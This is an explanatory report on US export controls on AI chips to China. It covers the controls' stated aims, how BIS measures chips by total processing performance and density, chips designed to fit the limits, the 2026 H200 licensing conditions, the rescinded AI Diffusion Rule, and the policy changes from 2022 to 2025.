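# Can export controls on AI chips stay effective as the limits and China's own chips change?

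## What are AI chip export controls meant to achieve?

AI chip export controls are US government rules that determine which foreign buyers may obtain the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence in data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces them. The current controls date from October 2022 and affect China most. BIS has tightened, loosened and rewritten them several times since. US officials have given more than one reason for them, so whether the controls work depends partly on which goal they are judged against.

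### Why chips matter, and who makes them

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations over a large body of data and using the results to adjust the model's internal numbers. They spread this work across thousands of AI chips that constantly exchange results. Producing one answer with the finished model takes far less computation than training it, but a popular model serves millions of people, so the total can still be large. For running models, a chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data to and from its memory, often matters as much as its speed at arithmetic.

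In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, doubling about every six months. For a country or company, total computing power is what matters, meaning the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. A developer whose chips are half as fast needs twice as many, plus the electricity and networking to run them together.

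McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, considers chips the only part of AI in which the United States clearly leads China, and judges China equal or ahead in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and power generation. Others would rank the two countries differently. Whatever the ranking, chips are easier for a regulator to control than algorithms or data, which can be sent over a network. Servers have to be physically shipped, and very few companies can make the chips inside them.

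Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, feeds it data. Nearly all of the best HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC and the memory makers depend on machines from a few suppliers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. The Trump administration wrote in its *2025 AI Action Plan* that the United States and its allies have "near-monopolies" on many of the parts and production steps that chipmaking requires.

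China has its own chip supply chain, with Huawei as the leading designer and SMIC as the leading manufacturer. US rules keep Chinese designers from ordering advanced AI chips from TSMC, and US and allied rules keep SMIC from buying the best chipmaking equipment. The controls therefore restrict both finished chips and the means of making them. Restricting finished chips achieves much less if China can make good substitutes, and its ability to do so depends partly on Dutch and Japanese export decisions.

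### How an export control works

BIS gets its main powers from the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. Its basic tool is the license requirement, which bars anyone from sending a given item to a given place or customer without BIS's permission. An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The classification of an AI chip depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines the chip's peak speed with the bit length of the numbers it works on. Once a chip is abroad, a separate license may be needed to send it to another foreign country (a "reexport") or to hand it to a new user in the same country (an "in-country transfer").

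Exporters can ship items that require a license if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves their application, and their chances depend on its review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is an exceptional reason to approve, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its merits. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the BIS rule that began the present controls, used both policies. It presumed denial for most applications covering China, but applied case-by-case review to chipmaking items going to plants in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries. For those applications, BIS said it would consider the technology level, customers and compliance plans.

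The license review policy affects how many companies apply. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for direct exports to China. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected this to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed. The change was narrow, since BIS still presumes denial if an H200 would reach China through a third country or if the buyer is a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary.

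China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which face the strictest chip controls. China here includes Hong Kong, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats Macau in much the same way. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that the license requirement also covers companies located elsewhere if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

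TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so a law covering only goods that leave American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to foreign-made items that meet two conditions, which Congress set out in a 2024 provision on Iran, carried in the U.S. Code as a note to the 2018 Act. First, the item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Second, it must be bound for the country in question. Nearly every leading AI chip meets the first condition because American software and machines are so common in advanced chipmaking. BIS created rules of this type for advanced chips and for supercomputers in October 2022. The version for advanced chips now has worldwide reach, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting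 GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States can therefore forbid a sale by a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer without Taiwan's approval, but it still needs someone there to detect the sale if it goes ahead.

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy a cluster of Nvidia chips could still rent time on one in another country, because renting does not move chips across a border. On November 19, 2026, BIS began to require a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

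### The aims officials have given

In October 2022, BIS justified the controls first on military grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming, and to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state works to remove the barriers between civilian and defense industry. This policy makes it hard for sellers to tell which items will end up in a weapons program, so a rule for the whole country is easier to defend than one that covers only named military buyers.

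Three weeks before the rule took effect, Jake Sullivan (2022) had already set out a wider aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said that the United States had until then followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The sliding scale would allow a chip to be sold once American buyers had moved two generations ahead, but under Sullivan's standard a chip's age would not justify selling it if it would still help competitors catch up. Politicians have continued to talk about a lead since the change of administration. When the rule on rented computing power came out, Representative John Moolenaar welcomed it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it would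 help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

The Trump administration has given much more weight to another aim, keeping the world using American technology. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), a July executive order, made it policy to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" by spreading American ones. The order set up a program in which groups of companies propose complete export packages, from chips and cloud services to models and applications, and the government backs the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The White House warned in its action plan the same month that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that drove countries to America's rivals. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called this a marked departure from the Biden administration's reliance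 on restriction.

The order and the plan were written with allies and other friendly countries in mind. In January 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, applied similar reasoning to China itself. He said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling China the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

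### Where the aims conflict

The law does not rank these purposes. In the 2018 Act, Congress asked for controls on anything that would add significantly to a rival's military potential, but only after the government had fully considered their effect on the US economy. It also called for American leadership in science and technology, which it said requires American firms to be competitive in world markets. It wanted the system to be both predictable and flexible. The government may use its powers only to further all these objectives together, so an administration that favors strict controls and one that favors exports can each find support in the Act.

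Denying China military uses of AI chips and keeping a lead in AI are separate goals, and success at each has to be measured differently. A weapons laboratory may need only a small share of the computing power that a country's AI companies use, so the United States could keep a very wide lead in commercial AI even if the Chinese military had every chip it wanted. Conversely, if BIS could verify that a Chinese internet company would never work for the army, the military argument against selling it chips would no longer apply, but the argument about keeping a lead would be just as strong because the company competes with American AI companies.

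The H200 decision put two goals in conflict, keeping America's lead and spreading American technology. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Kessler's claim and McGuire's can both be true, because the sales would win customers for American chips and also speed up Chinese AI. BIS tried to serve both goals by attaching conditions to the sales. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that shipments of a chip to China and Macau would be at most half of what they had shipped to American users, and that no American order would be delayed. BIS said the purpose was to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" American capabilities or supply. This standard is much weaker than Sullivan's, because it would still be met if China almost caught up with the United States.

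Chips sold to a friendly buyer in a third country may end up serving a Chinese one. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to address this risk by sorting countries into three tiers. In *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who accepted security conditions. Industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

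In November 2026, BIS added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. It exempted qualifying buyers that have American headquarters or an American parent company. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau also said the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". A data center company in Kuala Lumpur may now have to wait for a license that an American competitor in the same city does not need. BIS credited the text of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so the agency that runs the controls does not always decide their purpose.

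### Five tests of effectiveness

The controls have such mixed aims that "do they work?" is too broad a question. It helps to split it into five narrower questions, each with its own evidence.

| Test | What a control must do to pass | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Reduce the number of restricted chips that reach the target | Licensed sales, smuggling cases, trade data |
| Computing power | Reduce the target's total computing power from all sources | Imports, home production and rented capacity, added together |
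| AI progress | Slow the target's development or use of AI | Model performance, the time lag behind American models, the scale of service |
| Deterrence | Make violators and rival governments hold back for fear of a penalty or a loss of supply | Prosecutions, evasion, rivals' choices |
| Partners | Keep allied governments and companies cooperating | Matching controls abroad, joint enforcement, continued purchases |

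The tests of chips, computing power and AI progress should compare what happened with what would have happened without the control. The control may still pass the computing power test if China's stock grows every year, as long as it would otherwise have grown faster. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, which is why much of the argument rests on estimates.

An export control can reduce a country's chip imports without reducing the total computing power available to it. Analysts compare different chips using H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power, on paper, of a single Nvidia H100. In a hypothetical case, a country with no control on it would import 500,000 units in a year and make 100,000 itself. A control cuts imports to 200,000, but domestic manufacturers, facing less American competition, raise their output to 250,000, and local companies rent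 another 200,000 abroad. The total is then 650,000 units, compared with 600,000 without the control. Congress had a version of this problem in mind when it wrote in the 2018 Act that controls by one country on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective. Specialists use the term "foreign availability" for cases where buyers can get enough of a comparable item elsewhere.

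Having less computing power does not necessarily slow AI development, at least not in the way people expect. Developers who are short of chips can look for more efficient methods, learn from what American laboratories publish, or put all their chips into one project. They may then match a leading model on tests but still be unable to serve many customers, a limitation that model rankings would not show. Chip shipments can also fall within months, while the effect on models comes later, after the shortage has kept developers from building data centers and starting training runs.

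Deterrence is harder to measure than any of these aims because it leaves little evidence when it works. A low number of smuggling cases may mean that traders fear prison, that investigators are not looking, or that smuggling is pointless because renting chips is legal. A threat to cut off supply also restrains a rival government only while it still has supply to lose, so a control that permanently denies all chips may succeed in limiting the rival's supply but leave no influence over its conduct.

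Allied cooperation can also fail while the controls' other results look good. In its action plan, the White House asked allies to adopt American controls and not to "backfill", or sell China what American firms may not. It proposed using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs against allies that backfill. Voluntary agreement is slow. The Congressional Research Service, in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, notes that some policymakers and experts have come to favor smaller groups of like-minded states because consensus is hard to reach in the existing international arrangements. Forcing allies to comply is quicker and may keep chips out of China for years, but it also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to replace American software and machines wherever they can. The foreign direct product rule covers their goods only as long as they use American technology.

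## How do the limits sort chips, countries and customers?

BIS sorts chips with formulas, most of which date from October 2023. It sorts destinations with lists of countries, and customers partly by their ultimate parent company. A small change to a product or to a buyer's address can therefore make a sale legal or illegal.

### How BIS measures a chip

AI chips spend most of their time on one operation: they multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate and write it D = A × B + C. BIS bases total processing performance (TPP) on it:

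TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The formula contains a 2 because data sheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied, or in the longer number if their lengths differ. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up the TPP of each.

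Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and many chips perform twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying speed by bit length puts both on one scale. In an example from BIS, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. Exporters use the manufacturer's advertised peak speed, leaving out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. A developer may get much less than this peak, depending on memory, networking and software.

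Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS counts only the area of logic dies (pieces of silicon) built with the non-planar, or three-dimensional, transistors used in modern chipmaking. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding memory or older, cheaper silicon.

In January 2026 BIS added a limit on "total DRAM bandwidth". DRAM is a computer's working memory and includes HBM. BIS defines the measure as the combined rate, in gigabytes per second (GB/s), at which data can move between the processor and all of its DRAM, inside or outside the chip's package. An exporter may leave out memory that the processor reaches over its links to other devices only if it counts that traffic as "interconnect bandwidth" instead. Interconnect bandwidth excludes connections within the package, so HBM in the processor's package always counts toward the memory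 limit.

### Six chips against the limits

The October 2023 rule has two classes of controlled chips. The code 3A090 is their entry on the US control list.

| Class | TPP and performance density | Data center chips going to China in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | License, or 25 days' notice to BIS, which could object |

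BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800. The exemption covers most gaming processors. Exporters could use the notice procedure for gaming processors above 4,800.

The next table applies the formula to the peak rates that manufacturers publish. The Ascend 950 rates are those Huawei announced in September 2025. American limits do not govern what Huawei sells in China, so its chip is included only for comparison.

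| Chip | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2023 class | January 2026 band (TPP under 21,000, bandwidth under 6,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 4,000 | Neither | Inside |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | About 2,000 | Upper | Inside |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 | 1,600 or 4,000, depending on version | Upper, if it were American | Inside, if it were American |
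| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 4,800 | Upper | Inside |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 at 16 bits | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Upper | Inside |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 8,000 | Upper | Outside on both |

The B300's official TPP is based on its 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia made unusually fast. At 8 or 16 bits, its TPP would be about 36,000, so a buyer who needs those formats gets a third less computing power than the official TPP.

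### Chips designed to fit

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a license to export a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Fast links between chips matter most in training, so this test let BIS restrict the chips best suited to large clusters and leave alone those mostly used on their own.

Nvidia's A100 had links of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia slowed them to 400 GB/s and sold the chip in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the newer H100 by cutting the links from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Both versions for China kept the full arithmetic speed of the originals, so the H800's TPP was more than three times the 4,800 limit. Nvidia could sell it without a license because a chip needed one only if it reached both the TPP and link-speed limits.

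A year later BIS wrote that some chips outside the limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, and it removed chip-to-chip speed from the test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to put a chip in the upper class, and the A800 and H800 both qualified.

BIS added performance density to prevent another workaround, replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. On paper, three chips with a TPP of 1,600 can do as much arithmetic as one with a TPP of 4,800. Under the 2023 limits, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 250 square millimeters has a density of 6.4, which puts it in the upper class. To escape both classes, its designer would have to spread the same computing power over more than 500 square millimeters, and the buyer would pay for silicon that doesn't make the chip faster.

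The density rule also lowers the practical ceiling for a single-die chip to a TPP just under 2,400. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more is free of control only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon. Chipmaking machines cannot print a single die much larger than about 850 square millimeters. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's designs came close to that size before the company began joining two dies in one package.

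Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. Its die was as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimeters, so its density was only about 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. It had about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, at 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. The 2023 limits did not cover memory.

The H20's fast memory made it much more useful for running models than its TPP suggests. To write each new word, or piece of a word, a chip has to read the language model's internal numbers from memory. If these fill 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could be faster for one user at a time. A company serving many users at once can use each reading for all of them, which reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. The H100 is then faster because it does arithmetic more quickly. Arithmetic usually matters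 more in training too, so the H20 was a poor substitute for the H100 there.

Nvidia broke no rule with the A800, H800 or H20. Chip firms reduce whatever a limit measures and keep everything else as good as they can, so the limit's effect depends on how much buyers need what was reduced. The A800 and H800 lost only the speed of the links between chips, and skilled engineers can partly make up for that by arranging the work so that chips communicate less. The H20 lost most of its arithmetic speed, which a buyer could replace only by using many more chips. BIS imposed a separate license requirement on the H20 in April 2025.

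### The January 2026 band

When BIS moved to case-by-case review in January 2026, it set limits far above the old ones. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 GB/s. BIS named AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200 as examples. The TPP limit is less than half a percent above the MI325X's TPP, while the H200 is at about three quarters of both limits.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent change in US policy cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The ratios in the table are nearly the same, with the B300's TPP about 23 times the H20's and 3.4 times the H200's. But BIS still decides on each H200 application and can refuse, so "uncontrolled" is too strong a word for that chip.

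They also found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data center chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth has taken more than three years to double. If both trends continue, a fixed TPP limit will fall behind the best American chips much faster than a fixed bandwidth limit. The January limits would then still allow chips with fairly modern memory but arithmetic speeds several generations old. Such chips would be more useful to companies that run models than to companies that train them.

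The limits leave room for a chip more powerful than the H200, but BIS made it hard to export one designed for China. The rule's summary limits the new policy to chips that were already commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The binding text does not repeat that date, but it ties exports to American sales of the same product, and a chip sold only in China has no such sales. Exporters must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. Nvidia could still offer a new design to American customers first, but it would have to be good enough for them to buy in quantity.

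#### Volume and supply

Exports of a chip to China and Macau are capped at 50 percent of the amount shipped to US customers. The binding text measures the cap in total TPP, while BIS's explanation refers to shipments, but the limit is the same either way for a single product. The US total covers the period from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the license application. If a company had delivered 800,000 H200s to American users by then, it could apply to export up to 400,000. An older chip with a long American sales history therefore starts with a large allowance, while even a successful new chip has a small one at first.

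The promise not to delay American orders allows for normal lead times and covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, including newer ones that China cannot buy. The exporter must also certify that it will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. BIS can check shipment records fairly easily, but it is harder to establish whether capacity was diverted, because that depends on what a manufacturer such as TSMC would have made without the Chinese order.

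#### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. It may test a representative sample that it selects. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It checks TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package, although BIS set no limit on the last two.

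Chips from a Taiwanese factory therefore have to pass through the United States to reach China. A direct shipment from Taiwan would not get a license anyway, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for exports from abroad. Testing is the easiest condition to verify, since it happens in the United States and produces a physical result, but it can't show who will use the chip.

#### Customer screening

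BIS relies on paperwork for that. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no prohibited party will have remote access to them. It also describes the site's physical security and obtains an account of how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela or Macau, including foreign companies whose parent companies are based there. The buyer needs BIS's agreement to pass on models trained on the chips to users not listed in the application.

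Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it did not explain how it would inspect the use of a data center inside China. An American laboratory would detect a false statement about a chip's speed, but a false statement about a data center's customers might never be discovered. Even if it were, the chips would already be beyond the reach of BIS.

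### Three groups of countries

The H200 conditions apply to buyers in a country that BIS already treats as high risk. BIS tried to set rules for buyers everywhere else with the AI Diffusion Rule. It never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but the text remains the fullest example of how country tiers are supposed to work.

Earlier controls had concentrated on keeping even small numbers of advanced chips from certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) addressed large clusters in other parts of the world. It was meant to keep the biggest clusters, those able to train the most advanced models, in places with a low risk of theft or diversion. The rule therefore required a license to send upper-class chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country, quantity and customer.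 It also controlled the weights (the internal numbers that training produces) of the most advanced closed models.

| Group | Members | Access to upper-class chips | What BIS wanted to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands | No license for companies from the group, if they certify how they will use and transfer the chips | Outsiders using an ally as a base to obtain chips or train frontier models |
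| Middle | All other countries outside Country Group D:5 and Macau | Small orders without a license, larger ones up to a national cap, more for trusted operators | Diversion to China, and very large clusters without strong security |
| Bottom | Country Group D:5, including China and Russia, and Macau | Presumption of denial | Military and intelligence use of even small numbers of chips |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) reports caps on about 120 countries. To choose the allies in the top group, BIS considered whether a government had measures against diversion and whether local firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. BIS put Poland, Israel, Singapore and India in the middle group.

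A company in an allied country got the benefits of the top group only if its headquarters and those of its ultimate parent were also in the group, so the Tokyo office of a Chinese or Emirati firm did not qualify. Qualifying buyers had to promise not to pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models, without BIS's permission.

### Caps and trusted operators

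A middle-group country could receive up to 790 million TPP under ordinary licenses from 2025 to 2027, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). BIS would presume approval up to the cap and refuse applications beyond it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the cap at about 50,000 advanced chips, which is roughly the number of H100s it would allow. The same cap would allow fewer than 15,000 B300s, because a cap in TPP permits fewer chips as they improve, while the total computing power stays the same. Governments that aligned their export controls and technology security with those of the United States could have their caps doubled.

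Small buyers could each receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS added up purchases across each ultimate parent company and its subsidiaries, so a corporate group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. These purchases did not count toward the national cap, which covered only licensed chips.

Companies planning larger data centers could apply to become "validated end users", a kind of trusted operator. Universal status was for companies from the top group. It let them build data centers in any country outside the bottom group without seeking a license each time, as long as they kept to limits on location:

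- at most 25 percent of the company's total AI computing power outside the top group
- at most 7 percent in any one country outside the top group
- for American companies, at most 50 percent outside the United States

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in Malaysia. BIS accepted that American developers might need clusters abroad to keep their lead. The percentages allowed these clusters to grow while most of the computing power stayed at home or with close allies.

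National status covered one country at a time and was open to companies from the middle group only if their government had an arrangement with Washington. Each company could install 633,000,000 TPP per country in early 2025, and the allowance rose in steps to 5,064,000,000 by 2027. The final figure is equivalent to about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the ordinary cap for a whole country. Trusted operators' chips did not count toward that cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

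In return for these allowances, operators had to meet strict physical and digital security standards, have no ties to the Chinese military and report twice a year where their chips were. Applicants for national status had to show how they would prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. According to AGORA's text, operators also had to show that they did not depend on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A data center company that wanted the larger allowance would therefore have had to do without Huawei's AI chips. BIS was using access to American chips to spread American security practices and to keep a Chinese competitor out of the largest foreign data centers.

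### Where the boundaries invite rerouting

When a chip is legal to buy in one country and scarce in another, anyone who can move it, or buy it through a company registered elsewhere, can profit. By October 2023, BIS had seen credible public reports that some Chinese companies were responding to the earlier limits by buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. It extended the license requirement to more countries and to companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent. In 2025, BIS cited purchases by such subsidiaries as one reason for requiring licenses worldwide.

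A test based on headquarters depends on accurate information about who owns a company. A subsidiary that openly belongs to a Chinese internet company is easy to recognize, but a new company in a third country, with local directors and a Chinese customer that appears only after delivery, is much harder to spot. The small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule would have appealed to such buyers, because ten front companies with no visible connection could together have ordered about 17,000 H100s a year without a license. Each company would have had to sign a certificate, and exporters would have had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. These steps would have given investigators a record, but they would not have stopped a well-prepared fraud in advance.

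The national caps could have caused rerouting too. Every middle-group country received the same default allowance, so Malta's was as large as India's. Indian companies could have used up their country's allowance while most of Malta's remained free. A data center builder would have had a reason to put chips in a small country and serve customers elsewhere over the network. This would have been legal for most customers, and it would have made national totals a poor guide to who was using the computing power.

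Some rerouting of demand would have suited BIS because it would have drawn large clusters toward the countries that the agency considered safest. A developer in a capped country could still use finished AI models over the internet and rent computing power in an allied country for most work short of training the most advanced models.

The tiers never came into force, so nobody knows how much trade they would have shifted, or in which direction. The license requirements of November 2026 cover far fewer places, so a reseller who cannot get a license for Malaysia can look for a buyer in more countries that don't require one.

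## How have the limits changed since 2022, and why?

BIS tightened the limits in every major chip rule from October 2022 to January 2025. Over the next two years the government both tightened and loosened limits, and it made several decisions through private notices to companies or social media posts instead of published rules. BIS has to explain a published rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Outsiders have to work out the reasons for the other decisions from company filings and officials' remarks.

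### From the first notice to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first restriction came on August 26, 2022, when the government privately notified Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. According to Nvidia's report to investors, the government wanted to address the risk of military use. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company with immediate effect. On October 7, BIS released the general rule, which covered every company's chips and also restricted chipmaking equipment. It gave weapons design and surveillance as its main reasons.

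BIS announced its first big revision in October 2023, and most of it took effect on November 17. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) summarized the reasons as closing loopholes and limiting Beijing's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia's A800 and H800 exploited the most obvious loophole. The law firm also relayed press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year, so chip companies had early warning that a product designed to fit the limits might not stay legal for long.

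The 2023 revision still let Chinese companies buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which they need to make their own AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) ended this on December 2. It set the limit low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production, and it applied to HBM made in South Korea. BIS said it wanted to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. The control did not cover HBM already mounted beside a processor, so Nvidia could still ship H20s to China with HBM that Huawei could no longer legally buy as a separate part.

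In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued two more rules. One dealt with chip designers who conceal their real customer, a problem that became public after analysts found TSMC-made silicon in Huawei processors. Under this rule, factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has BIS's approval or the factory can show otherwise. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15 (Hogan Lovells, 2025). This gave the next administration time to keep or drop the rule.

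### The H20 ban and its reversal

The Trump administration first tightened the limits. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia that the company needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip with comparable memory or interconnect bandwidth. Five days later, it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors that the government was concerned about H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. AMD faced a similar requirement for its MI308.

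The mention of memory bandwidth suggests that the H20 was also restricted because its fast memory suited it to running models, a use that was growing quickly. Members of Congress had been calling for restrictions on the H20 since January, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones. The government cited neither this use nor the calls from Congress as its reason, so their influence is an inference.

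On May 13, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Industry and partner governments had made the same complaints. BIS promised a replacement but left the old text in the regulations, which caused confusion later.

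The license requirement for the H20 lasted three months in practice. On July 14, a few days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that week that the H20 was Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume sales of rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, also that week, described the H20 as leverage in the trade talks.

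Nobody claimed that the risk of diversion to a supercomputer had gone away. An official could have accepted the reason given in April and still judged the magnets more valuable, but in that case the license requirement was useful to the US government mainly as something to trade.

In August Trump confirmed that, as a further condition, Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 to China. He said that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down. This was the first time the US government had openly sought a share of sales in return for export licenses.

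### No to the B30A, yes to the H200

Nvidia had meanwhile designed the B30A, a chip for China from its new Blackwell generation. It had one die where the B300 has two, which would give it half the B300's official TPP, or about 27,000. That is more than eleven times the H20's TPP. In August Trump had talked of allowing a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent.

Trump decided not to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a Blackwell chip, to China. In an interview broadcast on November 2, 2025, three days after he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, he said he would keep the most advanced chips for the United States. His press secretary added that the administration was not interested in selling Blackwell chips to China "at this time". The Information then reported that the White House had told federal agencies it would not allow sales of the B30A to China. According to the Wall Street Journal,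 senior advisers had persuaded Trump not to raise Blackwell sales with Xi. The government did not publish a decision or a detailed reason.

The two leaders did agree on a truce, and it included the clearest example of a change to export controls made as part of a bargain with Beijing. A September rule had extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they held at least a 50 percent stake. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule from November 10, and the White House listed the suspension among the American commitments, alongside Chinese commitments on rare earths.

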